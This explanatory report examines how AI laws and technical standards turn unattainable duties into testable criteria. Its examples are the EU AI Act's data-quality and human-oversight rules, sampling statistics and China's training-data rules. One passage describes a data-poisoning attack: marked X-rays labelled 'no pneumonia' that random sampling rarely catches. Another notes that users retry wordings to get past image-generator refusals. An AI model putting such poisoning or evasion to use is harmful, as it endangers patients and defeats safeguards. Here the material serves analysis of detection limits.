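# How technical standards for machine learning turn unattainable absolute requirements into testable criteria

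## What an absolute requirement is and how a standard makes it testable

An absolute requirement is a legal duty worded without any allowance for failure. Food and drug laws have long contained such duties, and recent laws on artificial intelligence have added new ones. Nobody can meet some of these duties to the letter, or at least nobody can show that they have. Legislators, regulators and standards bodies then replace these duties with testable criteria, which are conditions that an assessor can find met or not met on evidence. Much of this happens in technical standards, in which committees of experts set out agreed requirements and methods for a product or an organisation.

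For machine learning, the two leading examples come from the AI Act, which regulates AI systems on the European Union's market. Its first draft, the European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), required the data sets behind a high-risk system to be "free of errors and complete". It also required the overseer, the person assigned to monitor the system in use and intervene, to be able to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations. High-risk systems get the strictest rules short of a ban because of where people use them, such as in hiring, border control or medical devices.

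The legislators softened both phrases before the Act became law. In the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, data sets must be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible". On the Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers need only "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", "as appropriate and proportionate". Above the legal text of Article 10, the Commission prints a plain-language summary that has no legal force. This summary still omits "to the best extent possible" and says the data must be "relevant, representative, and free of errors".

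### What the data are for

Machine learning fits a system to examples, so faults in the examples can cause faults in the system. For instance, a developer might build a system that checks chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia. Each X-ray in the developer's collection has a label, "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", which records the answer the system is trained to give. A label error is a data item whose label is wrong.

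Developers divide their examples into three sets, and the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3* follow that practice. They use training data to fit the "learnable parameters", the internal numbers (often millions or billions of them) that turn an input into an output. They use validation data to tune settings that the fitting doesn't determine, such as how long to train, and to catch overfitting, in which a system memorises its examples and does badly on new ones. They may set aside part of the training set for validation. Finally, they use testing data to check the system's expected performance independently before it goes on the market.

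A wrong label in the training set pulls the system towards a wrong answer, though thousands of similar, correctly labelled examples may outweigh it. A wrong label in the test set distorts the system's measured accuracy. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 X-rays in a test set are labelled wrongly. A system that read every image correctly would score 97%. A system that repeated the labellers' 30 mistakes and made no others would score 100%, and an assessor who saw only the scores would prefer it. Article 10 applies the same standard of correctness to the training, validation and testing sets, except that for systems built without training it applies only to the testing data.

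### Three ways for a duty to be out of reach

Some requirements are impossible to meet. Read literally, a "complete" data set would contain every kind of case the system will ever encounter, but a hospital's next patient may have a combination of illnesses that isn't in any archive. Fully understanding a large neural network also seems impossible at present, because its developers can list every parameter and still fail to predict what it will do with an unfamiliar input.

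Other requirements might be met without anyone being able to prove it. A collection of a million labelled X-rays could, through care and luck, contain no wrong labels. To know that, an inspector would have to re-examine every image without making a mistake. Manufacturers deal with this kind of problem through acceptance sampling, which means judging a whole batch by inspecting a random part of it. Sampling can give good evidence that errors are rare, but it cannot establish that the uninspected items have none.

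A duty may also depend on a word with no agreed meaning. "Error" could include a label on an X-ray that two competent radiologists read differently, a duplicate image, or a correct diagnosis filed under an outdated code. "Understand" is even harder to define. It could mean that an overseer can recite the manual, predict which images the system will get wrong, or explain why it got a particular image wrong. Each meaning requires a different test, and the legislators did not specify which they meant.

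"Free of errors" has all of these problems. Adding "to the best extent possible" makes the requirement attainable, but it still lacks a definition of an error and a way of counting errors. The assessor must now also work out what was possible, perhaps for this provider with this budget. Similarly, when the legislators changed "fully" to "properly", they made the requirement less demanding but left the verb as vague as before.

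### From law to standard to assessment

Since 1985, under a policy known as the New Approach, EU legislators have limited product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards, according to the European Ombudsman. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. *Making digital regulation work* (2025), a paper on the role of standards in the AI Act, describes the Act's requirements for high-risk systems as "deliberately abstract" and the standards as the means of making them more prescriptive.

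An abstract duty differs from an absolute one, however. When a committee spells out what "appropriate" data governance involves, it adds detail to a duty that somebody can perform. To spell out "free of errors", it has to decide how many errors are tolerable, or what will count instead of their absence. That decision affects how much protection people get, so it looks much more like legislation than engineering. According to the Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*, harmonised standards under the EU's approach have to offer "a guaranteed level of protection" on the essential requirements, and since nobody can guarantee zero errors, somebody has to choose that level.

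The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards sets out the route from law to standard:

1. The Commission sends a standardisation request to the European standards bodies, stating which legal requirements it wants covered. For the AI Act it named ten areas, the quality of data sets and human oversight among them.
2. Two of those bodies, CEN and CENELEC, draft the text in a joint committee called JTC 21, whose experts come from industry, academia and civil society. Commission officials attend and comment but do not draft.
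3. The Commission reviews the published standard to see whether it accurately reflects the law.
4. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. An annex to the standard maps each legal requirement to the clauses that deal with it.

The citation gives the standard its legal force. A provider, the company or body that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, then gains a presumption of conformity if it follows the standard. This means it is treated as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless public authorities prove otherwise. Under *Article 40* of the Act, the presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover" the requirements, so a data standard with no clause on outdated records would create no presumption on that point. Providers may demonstrate compliance without the standard, but then they have to make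 the case themselves. Where suitable standards are missing, *Article 41* allows the European Commission to write "common specifications", which carry the same presumption.

The last step is conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating that a system fulfils the requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, from education to the courts, the provider assesses its own system by "internal control", without a notified body (an independent assessor designated by a national authority). The rules are stricter for biometric systems. Their providers may choose between internal control and a notified body only if they have fully applied the harmonised standards. If they have applied them in part or not at all, they must use a notified body. AI built into products that EU safety law already covers follows the procedure for the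 product.

How a committee words the criterion therefore matters a great deal. In most cases the provider checks its own compliance with it before the sale, and an authority that later doubts the result has to prove the provider wrong.

So far this route has produced one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, which covers the provider's quality management system. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and its citation took effect on 14 October, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. Standards on data quality and human oversight were still in development in late October.

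The delay affected the law itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, raised the openness of the drafting process with the Commission (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her concern is fair if the committees are deciding levels of protection.

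### Six ways of rewriting an absolute

An absolute requirement keeps the whole burden on the provider and gives it no numerical threshold to use as a defence. But if every provider is in breach, an authority has to choose whom to pursue, and a careful provider has no legal advantage over a careless one. Regulators facing this problem have mostly rewritten the requirement, using six kinds of method.

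1. They add a qualifier. Data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible".
2. They set a numerical tolerance, a stated amount of a defect that they will accept. American food regulators publish the number of insect fragments in 100 grams of peanut butter at which they will act.
3. They keep the zero and define it by what a named test can detect. An injectable drug passes the standard sterility test if nothing grows from the sampled containers during 14 days of incubation.
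4. They impose a process duty, a duty to carry out and record certain steps, whatever the result. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) presents EN 18286 as turning legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified".
5. They ask for a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under Article 9 of the AI Act a provider has to reduce the risks of a high-risk system until it can judge what is left to be acceptable.
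6. They require disclosure of what remains. When one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, the July 2026 amendments generally oblige the original provider to pass on "known limitations and failure modes".

The choice determines what an assessor examines. With a tolerance or a test-defined zero, it is the product or a sample of it, and with a process duty, it is records. EN 18286 applies to organisations that provide AI systems in any sector, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard's subject as the definition, implementation and maintenance of a management system. An assessor could confirm every part of that without learning how many of the X-rays carry a wrong label. With disclosure, the assessor can check that the notice exists and perhaps that it is accurate, but the defect remains and the buyer has to deal with it.

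A qualifier makes a duty possible to meet but does not make it testable, so drafters usually pair it with something else. In Article 10, this is a duty to follow certain processes. The paragraph before the softened phrase requires the provider to have practices in place that include labelling and cleaning data, examining it for possible biases, and identifying gaps or shortcomings that prevent compliance. An assessor can check that these practices are in place, but that does not show whether the labels are correct.

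One provision of the July 2026 amendments combines several methods. The legislators wanted to ban AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A ban on every system capable of such output could have caught most general-purpose image generators. So, for systems not intended for the purpose, the ban applies only where such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" it. According to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the law, adequate safeguards must be in line with the state of the art and must "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the output. A qualifier and a judgement of acceptable risk thus turn a requirement to prevent the output into one to reduce its likelihood sufficiently.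 The recital lists many possible safeguards, such as refusal training and content filters, but gives no figure for "sufficiently".

### Four questions for judging the result

A duty that is impossible to meet has to be rewritten in this way, but the rewriting can be done well or badly. This report uses four questions to tell which. The questions are the report's own and do not come from any statute or standard.

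1. Could a product pass and still cause the harm?
2. Does the limit rest on evidence about harm?
3. Can someone other than the provider check it?
4. Does it tighten as methods improve?

The first question concerns the risk of hollowing out, where a product can meet the criterion while the harm the duty was meant to prevent continues. The provider of the X-ray system might keep exemplary records of its labelling procedure and still sell a system that misses pneumonia in elderly patients. Taken strictly, almost any criterion short of zero fails here, because some defective product will always pass. How easily defective products pass, and whether those that pass are the dangerous ones, is therefore what matters.

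A numerical limit can come from a study of what injures people, from what the industry already achieves, or from a committee's preference for round numbers, and it looks equally scientific in each case. A limit based on current practice has some value because it removes the worst producers from the market, but it gives no reason to think that the products that pass are safe.

How well outsiders can check compliance depends partly on the criterion and partly on their access to the evidence. Anyone with the data and a competent labeller can repeat the count behind an error rate in a random sample. If the criterion is the provider's own judgement that a risk is acceptable, an outsider can review the reasoning but has no measurement to repeat. Under internal control, the provider may keep the evidence for either criterion in its own files until an authority asks for it.

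The last two questions can conflict. A fixed percentage is easy to check, but it changes only when somebody revises the standard. The requirements set by "state of the art" and "to the best extent possible" change without a revision. Once better tools for finding label errors exist, last year's best effort no longer qualifies. But two assessors are also most likely to disagree about these phrases. Defining zero by a named test can avoid this conflict if somebody keeps the named test up to date, because a more sensitive test tightens the limit and a laboratory can still run it.

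## What testing can prove about zero errors

An inspector who re-reads 300 X-rays drawn at random from a collection of a million and finds no wrong labels has good evidence that errors are rare, but any of the 999,700 unread labels could still be wrong. Plant-health inspectors have the same problem when they decide whether to admit a shipment of imported fruit after opening a few boxes. Their international sampling standard, the International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), states that inspection by sampling "cannot prove the absence of a pest from a consignment". Many countries act on a single quarantine pest in the sample, but the standard notes that even if every shipment with a pest in its sample is refused, those admitted may still contain pests.

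### How much a clean sample rules out

A clean sample does limit how bad the collection can be. Let p be the share of labels that are wrong. A label drawn at random is correct with probability 1 − p, so n labels drawn independently are all correct with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean sample would be a remarkable piece of luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at luck of one in twenty, or 0.05, and ask which error rate would make a clean sample exactly that unlikely:

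(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value is the 95% upper limit, because at any higher error rate, n clean checks would happen less than 5% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is roughly 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons for any n above 30. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a particular complication can rule out only a risk above about 6%.

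For the 300 X-rays the limit is about 1%, so about 10,000 of the million labels could still be wrong. A limit of one in a million would take about three million clean checks, three times as many as there are X-rays. That calculation assumes an unlimited supply, such as a system's future decisions. A finite collection needs fewer checks once the sample is a large part of the whole, but the number can still be very large. To have a 95% chance of finding a single wrong label among a million, the inspector must read 950,000 of them.

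Beyond about a thousand items, the sample needed to test a data set grows little with the size of the set. According to a reference table in the IPPC standard, detecting a 1% infestation with 95% confidence takes a sample of 258 units from a shipment of 1,000 and 298 from a shipment of 200,000 or more. A 1% error rate, however, means ten errors in a thousand labels and 10,000 in a million.

The limit also leaves out what the inspector already knew. If a labelling team has made errors at a rate of about 2% for years, 30 clean checks on its latest batch give an upper limit of 9.5%, though nobody familiar with the team would believe the rate was that high. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for including such knowledge in the calculation as a "prior", a starting estimate that the new data revise. It warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use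 them in later decisions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. Both points are sound for a hospital choosing between two products, but they are harder to apply in regulation, because the provider would often supply the prior and has an incentive to judge its own data favourably.

### When the inspector also makes mistakes

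The calculation so far assumes that the inspector notices every wrong label. IPPC tells plant inspectors not to assume this, since an infected plant may show no symptoms and people make mistakes. If the inspector catches only a share s of the errors in the labels they check, the chance that a random check finds one falls from p to s × p, and the upper limit rises to about 3/(sn). Ruling out a 1% error rate then takes 299 clean checks from a perfect inspector, 373 from one who catches 80% of errors and 598 from one who catches half.

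Even checking every label can't prove that there are no errors if the inspector can miss some. An inspector who reads all million labels and catches each wrong one with a probability of 80% will miss a lone error 20% of the time, but will miss both of two errors only 4% of the time. Finding no errors therefore rules out two or more at the 95% level, but not a single error. If the inspector catches each error with a probability of only 50%, the same result rules out five or more.

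That is still far better than any modest sample could do, but it depends on the inspector's misses being independent, and often they won't be. If the labellers and the inspector trained at the same hospital and both learned to read a certain faint shadow as harmless, s is zero for that kind of error, and no number of checks can set an upper limit on how common it is.

Testing also cannot prove that an inspector is perfect. A tester could plant known errors in the batch and count how many the inspector flags. But by the same 3/n rule, an inspector who finds all 60 planted errors might still miss up to 5% of errors in the long run. The result also applies only to the kinds of error that the tester thought of planting.

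### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

A buyer of labelled data may not need to know the error rate, only whether to take the delivery. Acceptance sampling answers that narrower question. The US military first used it to judge equipment on delivery, and Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, adapted it to labels for machine learning. It works as follows:

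1. The buyer names an error rate that is good enough to accept and a higher one that is bad enough to reject.
2. The buyer and the seller settle how often they can live with a wrong verdict. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a batch at the good rate, and the consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a batch at the bad rate.
3. From these four numbers a program calculates a sample size, n, and an acceptance number, c, which is the most errors that the sample may contain.
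4. An inspector checks n items drawn at random. With c errors or fewer the whole batch passes, and with more it fails.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology works through a plan with n = 52 and c = 3 in NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*. If the batch is much larger than the sample, the probability of finding exactly d errors is

n! / (d! (n − d)!) × p^d × (1 − p)^(n − d)

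and the chance of acceptance is the sum of this expression for d = 0, 1, 2 and 3. When 3% of the labels are wrong, the four terms are 20.5%, 33.0%, 26.0% and 13.4%, so the batch passes about 93% of the time. Repeating the sum for other error rates gives the plan's operating characteristic curve. The middle column below gives points on it from NIST, and the last column applies the same formula to a stricter plan that allows no errors among the 52.

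| True error rate | Chance of passing, up to 3 errors allowed | Chance of passing, no errors allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.8% | 59% |
| 2% | 98.0% | 35% |
| 3% | 93.0% | 21% |
| 5% | 73.9% | 7% |
| 7% | 50.2% | 2% |
| 10% | 22.3% | 0.4% |
| 12% | 11.5% | 0.1% |

For a buyer who regards 2% wrong labels as good and 10% as bad, the first plan has a producer's risk of 2% and a consumer's risk of 22%. The second plan allows no errors in the sample, which cuts the consumer's risk to 0.4% but rejects 65% of good batches. Only a larger sample can lower both risks at once. Even the second plan passes a batch with 1% of its labels wrong more often than not.

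Passing also doesn't show how good an accepted batch is. If every batch from a labelling firm has 10% errors, the first plan accepts 22% of them, and every accepted batch still has 10% errors. Manufacturers deal with this by inspecting each rejected batch in full and replacing the defective items. If that inspection is flawless, the average error rate of everything shipped under this plan cannot exceed about 3.7%, however bad the supply. But this limit applies to the average over many batches, so it is of little use to someone assessing the one data set behind a medical device.

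A seller whose batch fails can also draw another sample. A batch with 10% errors has a 22% chance of passing on one draw and a 53% chance of passing at least once in three. IPPC forbids repeating a correctly performed sampling in the hope of a different result. Any sampling rule for training data, such as the one in China's standard, needs the same prohibition and someone able to enforce it, which is difficult when the provider draws the sample itself and keeps the records.

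Klie and colleagues tested such plans on real labels by running 1,000 simulated inspections on each of two public data sets whose errors earlier researchers had counted. In CoNLL 2003, a collection of sentences with the names marked, 6.4% of the sentences contained an error. In IMDB, a collection of film reviews sorted into positive and negative, about 2% of the labels were wrong. Their strict setting treated an error rate of 1% as good and 3% as bad. It rejected CoNLL almost every time, and an inspector who checked one sentence at a time and stopped once the result was clear needed about 92 sentences on average, compared with 585 for a single fixed sample. For IMDB the strict setting gave inconsistent results, because 2% lies between the two rates. So acceptance sampling can catch bad data with few checks, but it is much less help with data of middling quality, where a provider and an authority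 are most likely to disagree.

### Errors that a random sample tends to miss

All these figures concern the error rate of the collection as a whole. If patients over 90 make up 2% of the X-rays, a random sample of 300 will contain about six of them. Finding six correct labels is compatible with an error rate of up to 39% in that group, so the collection could pass even if a third of the labels for its oldest patients were wrong. Stratified sampling, in which the inspector draws a separate sample from each group, solves this problem well if somebody has identified the right groups in advance.

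Inspectors are more likely to miss clustered errors if they sample from only a few groups. Suppose the million X-rays sit in 1,000 equal folders and every label in ten of them is wrong, so the overall error rate is 1%. An inspector who checked 300 images drawn at random from the whole collection would miss the problem only 5% of the time. One who saved effort by picking three folders at random and checking 100 images in each would miss it 97% of the time. Klie and colleagues counted errors in CoNLL by sentence for a related reason, because their method assumes that errors occur independently and labels within a sentence depend on each other.

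Deliberate errors are even worse. An attacker might put a small mark on 100 X-rays of patients with pneumonia and label them "no pneumonia", so that the system learns to ignore the disease wherever the mark appears. A random sample of 300 from the million has only a 3% chance of including any of those images. The overall error rate is only one in 10,000, but the harm depends on where the errors are rather than how many there are. An inspector who suspects tampering would do better to search the places where it is most likely. IPPC allows such targeted sampling for finding pests, but the results can't support any statement about how common pests are in the shipment.

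### Why failed attempts do not show inability

The same asymmetry applies to what an AI system can do. A single forbidden picture proves that an image generator can produce one. If the generator refuses 3,000 test prompts, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 0.1% on its failure rate. At a million prompts a day, that rate would still allow 1,000 forbidden pictures. The limit also holds only for prompts drawn at random in the same way as the test prompts. Nobody has a list of all possible prompts to draw from, and users who want a forbidden picture try one wording after another until something works.

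Testers may also fail to find errors because of limits such as too little time or the wrong tools, a recurring worry in evaluations of real systems. This makes a violation easier to prove than to rule out. Under the EU's ban on systems that "reproducibly" create sexual images of people without their consent, an authority can make its case with one prompt that works repeatedly, but a provider cannot refute the charge in general, however many other prompts fail to produce such images.

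To show that a system will never fail in a given way, a developer needs an argument that covers every possible input, which testing cannot provide. For example, a system with no network connection cannot send an email, whatever the prompt. A mathematical proof about the system's behaviour would also work, as long as its assumptions hold. Similarly, testing cannot prove that an overseer meets the demand to "fully understand" a system's limitations. One wrong prediction reveals a gap in the overseer's understanding, but a perfect score shows only that the overseer could answer those questions.

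### Whether the law may demand the impossible

Perhaps the law should not impose a duty that nobody can show they have met. In *The Morality of Law*, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1969) argued that rules fail as law when people cannot follow them, for instance because the rules are secret, retroactive, unclear, constantly changing or require the impossible. He extended the objection to strict liability, which holds people liable for an outcome however careful they were.

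Gardner (2014), in *Some Rule-of-Law Anxieties about Strict Liability in Private Law*, thinks that Fuller slipped here. People held strictly liable could nearly always have avoided the outcome. They could have bought less dynamite or parked in a different street. What they lacked was assurance, because at the moment of acting they had no way to make certain that the bad outcome would not happen. This is a good description of "free of errors". A provider might produce a flawless data set, and it can always stay off the market, but it cannot make sure that the data set it sells is flawless. (A literally "complete" data set is another matter. There, staying off the market is the only way to comply, so the duty amounts to a ban.)

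Lack of assurance is still a defect in a law. Gardner accepts the argument of H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, that people should be able to foresee when the law will punish them and avoid it by their own choices. He gives the argument less weight in private law, where a loss has already happened and someone has to bear it. If the careful defendant is excused, the loss stays with the victim. On this reasoning, strict liability is easier to defend when a patient sues over a missed pneumonia than when an authority fines the provider for a wrong label that hurt nobody.

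In an earlier essay, *Obligations and Outcomes in the Law of Torts*, Gardner (2001) argues that strict liability does not force everyone to take extreme care. He separates obligations to succeed, where only the outcome counts, from obligations to try, where only the steps taken count. Strict liability imposes an obligation to succeed, so a reckless person who happens to injure nobody has complied. He also notes that extra care eventually stops helping and may do damage, as when a tightrope walker practises to exhaustion before the performance. Similarly, a fifth review of the same X-rays by tired radiologists could well introduce more errors than it removes.

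The distinction between an obligation to succeed and an obligation to try explains much of what standards do to absolute requirements. "Free of errors" is an obligation to succeed. Adding "to the best extent possible" turns it into something close to an obligation to try, and a process duty goes further by listing the steps to take. The change makes the duty checkable but drops the required outcome, which was the part that protected the patient.

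Liability rules could reintroduce the requirement of zero errors. A single discovered error proves a breach of an absolute duty, so such a duty works much better after an injury than as a condition for entering the market. Economists also have a reason to like strict liability, since a company that pays for all the harm it causes has a motive to prevent harm wherever prevention costs less, and to sell less of a product that stays dangerous. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, criticises courts for generally confining strict liability to activities that are uncommon as well as dangerous. However, the economic argument requires liability to depend on harm, rather than on a wrong label alone.

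An impossible duty can also serve as an aim. Fuller distinguished a morality of duty, which sets the conditions any social undertaking needs, from a morality of aspiration, which gives it a direction. As an aspiration, zero errors makes sense because it gives a provider with a 1% error rate a reason to try for 0.5%, which a fixed tolerance of 1% does not. But people do not usually pay fines for falling short of an ideal, so a statute that punishes breaches still needs a minimum that providers can reach.

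### Choosing the remainder

Statisticians can calculate how many checks are needed to test any minimum that a legislator picks. Halving the error rate that can be ruled out when no errors are found takes about twice as many checks, and the number doubles again if the inspector misses half the errors. The formulas work equally well for a tolerance of 0.1% or 10%. Klie and colleagues chose 1% and 3% to represent a strict regime, but no study of harm supports those figures.

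Unusually, IPPC explains how such numbers are chosen. An authority may set the level of infestation it wants to detect by analysing which level poses an unacceptable risk, by considering how well earlier treatments worked, or by judging that more intensive inspection would be impractical. The standard lets authorities require more confidence for plants meant for planting than for plants meant for eating, and tolerate a few quarantine pests in fruit bound for processing, where the pests are less likely to escape. Testing for a 1% error rate takes the same sample size whether the labels are for film reviews or pneumonia, but deciding whether that rate is acceptable requires knowing how the errors affect people.

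## How draft laws on AI were reworded

The EU's legislators argued over the wording of the AI Act from April 2021, when the European Commission published its proposal, to June 2024, when they signed the final text, but they never set a tolerance for wrong labels. The Commission drafts EU laws, but the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, and the European Parliament both propose changes and have to agree on a single text. Some of the Council's working papers from those years give reasons for the changes, so they help to show whether the legislators were correcting a phrase that nobody had meant literally or making compliance easier for providers.

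### From "free of errors" to "the best extent possible"

The Council of the EU's working paper *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021) contains comments that 17 governments made on the proposal in autumn 2021. At least seven of them wanted softer wording for the data requirement in Article 10(3), most because they considered error-free data unattainable. One government wrote, "Perfect data which are complete and free of errors do not exist," and Estonia, Spain and Denmark also called error-free data impossible.

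Sweden raised another objection, writing that developers may need "inaccurate" or "dirty" data, for example to detect hate speech online. Real abusive posts are full of misspellings and false statements, and a system trained on cleaned-up posts would miss much of what people write. But these faults do no harm if every post has the right label, so Sweden's example is about the missing definition of "error". Austria, by contrast, kept "free of errors and complete" and wanted the data to be up to date, diverse and inclusive as well.

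The Commission apparently never meant the phrase literally. In comments circulated as the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Denmark mentioned the Commission's explanation that error-free data were not the objective and that the requirement had to be seen in connection with the state of the art. Another government understood the Commission to mean "no relevant errors". Sweden pointed out that its own softer wording was in line with recital 44 of the proposal, so the Commission's explanatory text was already milder than its article.

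These two accounts of what the Commission meant are quite different. "No relevant errors" still requires zero errors, but only of the kind that matter. A wrong diagnosis in a patient's file would be a breach, but a harmless error such as a wrong postcode would not. If the state of the art sets the limit, even a wrong diagnosis is excusable when nobody in the field could have caught it.

France took over the Council's rotating presidency in January 2022 and drafted the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2022), dated 13 January. The text added "to the best extent possible" before "free of errors and complete" in the requirement for data sets. In the accompanying note, the presidency acknowledged that data sets "can never be completely free of errors". The text also moved a reference to the "generally acknowledged state of the art" from the article on risk management to Article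 8, so it applied to all the requirements for high-risk systems. This gave some idea of how to judge what was possible, especially as the draft named harmonised standards as one source for the state of the art.

Parliament adopted its amendments in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Parliament wanted data sets to be "appropriately vetted for errors". The final text kept the Council's phrase and added "in view of the intended purpose", according to the marked-up copy of the current Act in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The final text also changed "representative" to "sufficiently representative".

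Each version would have given an assessor a different job:

| Who proposed it | Wording on errors | What an assessor would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | "free of errors and complete" | Whether there is any error at all |
| Estonia, 2021 | the same, "considering the state of the art" | What good providers currently achieve |
| Denmark, 2021 | accuracy "appropriate to the intended purpose" | How many errors the use can bear |
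| Belgium, 2021 | "reliable" | What "reliable" means |
| Spain, 2021 | "fairly free of errors and fairly complete" | How many errors "fairly" allows |
| Council presidency, 2022 | "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" | Whether the provider could have done better |
| Parliament, 2023 | "appropriately vetted for errors" | Whether the provider looked for errors properly |
| Final text, 2024 | the presidency's phrase, "in view of the intended purpose" | Whether the provider could have done better, given the use |

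Denmark's wording bases the requirement on what the system is for, while the presidency's bases it on what the provider can do. Suppose a pneumonia detector is safe only if fewer than 1% of its training labels are wrong. A provider with only an old archive still has 4% wrong labels after its best efforts, so it meets the presidency's test but fails Denmark's. A second provider has 0.8% wrong labels, so its detector is clearly safer for patients and meets Denmark's test, but it fails the presidency's because the provider could easily have reached 0.3% by paying for a second reader.

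The words "in view of the intended purpose" might close that gap, if they mean that data too poor for the purpose never comply, however hard the provider tried. But they could equally mean that the data need only be as complete as the purpose requires, which would relax the duty further.

*Recital 67* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which explains Article 10, doesn't settle the matter but clarifies two other points. It says that data sets, "including the labels", should be as free of errors as possible. Article 10(3) never mentions labels, so this is the clearest sign that a wrong "no pneumonia" label counts as an error. The recital also states that the requirement should not affect privacy-preserving techniques. Spain had asked for something similar in 2021 and gave differential privacy as an example. That technique adds random noise to data or to results computed from them, so that outsiders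 can learn very little about any one person. Applying it to the data themselves introduces errors on purpose, so a literal ban on errors would have outlawed that use.

### What changed around the phrase

The legislators softened the required result but mostly added to the required steps. The proposal required providers to examine their data "in view of possible biases". The final Article 10(2) also requires "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" the biases they find, and its rules on data collection now cover where the data came from. One step became clearly weaker, because providers originally had to identify "any possible data gaps or shortcomings" and now need to identify only relevant ones that prevent compliance with the Act. Since compliance itself depends on what was possible, a provider could decide that it need not identify a gap it was unable to fill.

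The legislators also softened the robustness rules in Article 15. The proposal required high-risk systems to be "resilient as regards errors, faults or inconsistencies", while the final text requires them to be "as resilient as possible". The next paragraph of the article, on attackers who try to manipulate a system, still requires resilience without that qualifier, although engineers cannot guarantee that either. It adds only that the technical solutions must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks.

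The final text did keep one set of absolute words from the proposal. Under Article 13(2), a high-risk system's instructions must contain "concise, complete, correct and clear information". Providers can come much closer to meeting this requirement than to producing a flawless data set, because the instructions are short and providers write them themselves. The list of required contents also has limits. For example, it covers only "known and foreseeable" circumstances that may affect the system's accuracy, so a defect that nobody could have foreseen doesn't make the instructions incomplete.

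### From "fully understand" to "properly understand"

In its 2021 comments to the Council of the EU, Denmark supported human oversight in general but objected to the words "fully understand" in Article 14(4)(a). It wrote that providers would find it difficult to design measures that gave an overseer full understanding, partly because this also depended on "the competences of that specific individual". For example, the provider of an X-ray system can explain it clearly, but the hospital chooses who oversees it.

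The presidency's January 2022 text changed what the provider had to deliver. The proposal required oversight measures that would enable people to do a list of things, beginning with fully understanding the system. The new version required the provider to supply the system so that overseers could do these things, "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances". The presidency told the Council of the EU that it wanted to clarify that these technical requirements fell on the provider and to ensure that they were "not too excessive".

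The presidency seems to have struck out "fully" at the same time. Plain-text copies of the draft, which lose the strikethrough, read "fully to understand", an odd word order that makes sense if "to" replaced "fully". "Properly" came later, as did "relevant" before "capacities and limitations". Neither the draft nor the final text specifies who decides which limitations are relevant, so the provider, who writes the instructions, will initially decide.

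The rest of the sentence changed too, and this may matter more. The proposal required overseers to monitor the system "so that signs of anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" could be detected and addressed "as soon as possible". An assessor could test that fairly directly by planting faults in a trial run and recording how many the overseers noticed and how quickly. In the current text, as Osborne Clarke's copy shows, overseers must be able to monitor the system "including in view of detecting and addressing" such problems. Detection is now an aim rather than a required result, and the loose time limit is gone. The same trial would still be informative, but a provider whose overseers did badly could more easily argue that it had complied.

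Other parts of Article 14 became stricter. A stop button now has to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state", because some machines are dangerous if they stop halfway through a task. Where a system identifies people by their faces or other biometric data, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The presidency added that they must do so separately, and the final text requires them to have the necessary competence, training and authority. However, it also allows EU or national law to waive the two-person check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do a lot of harm.

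### A similar change in China

Chinese regulators made a comparable change to their rules for generative AI in 2023. The April draft from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, required providers to ensure the veracity and accuracy of their training data. The final rules, issued in July, require them to take "effective measures" to improve its veracity and accuracy.

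As in Europe, a duty to achieve a result became a duty to work towards it, but the Chinese wording demands less. The European phrase "to the best extent possible" requires a provider to go as far as it can, while "improve" requires only that the data get better. A provider that cut its share of false data from 20% to 19% could say that it had improved the data. The word "effective" does rule out a cleaning procedure that leaves the data as bad as before. The Chinese measures themselves set no required level, but a later national standard adds numbers.

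### Correcting a mistake or easing the pressure

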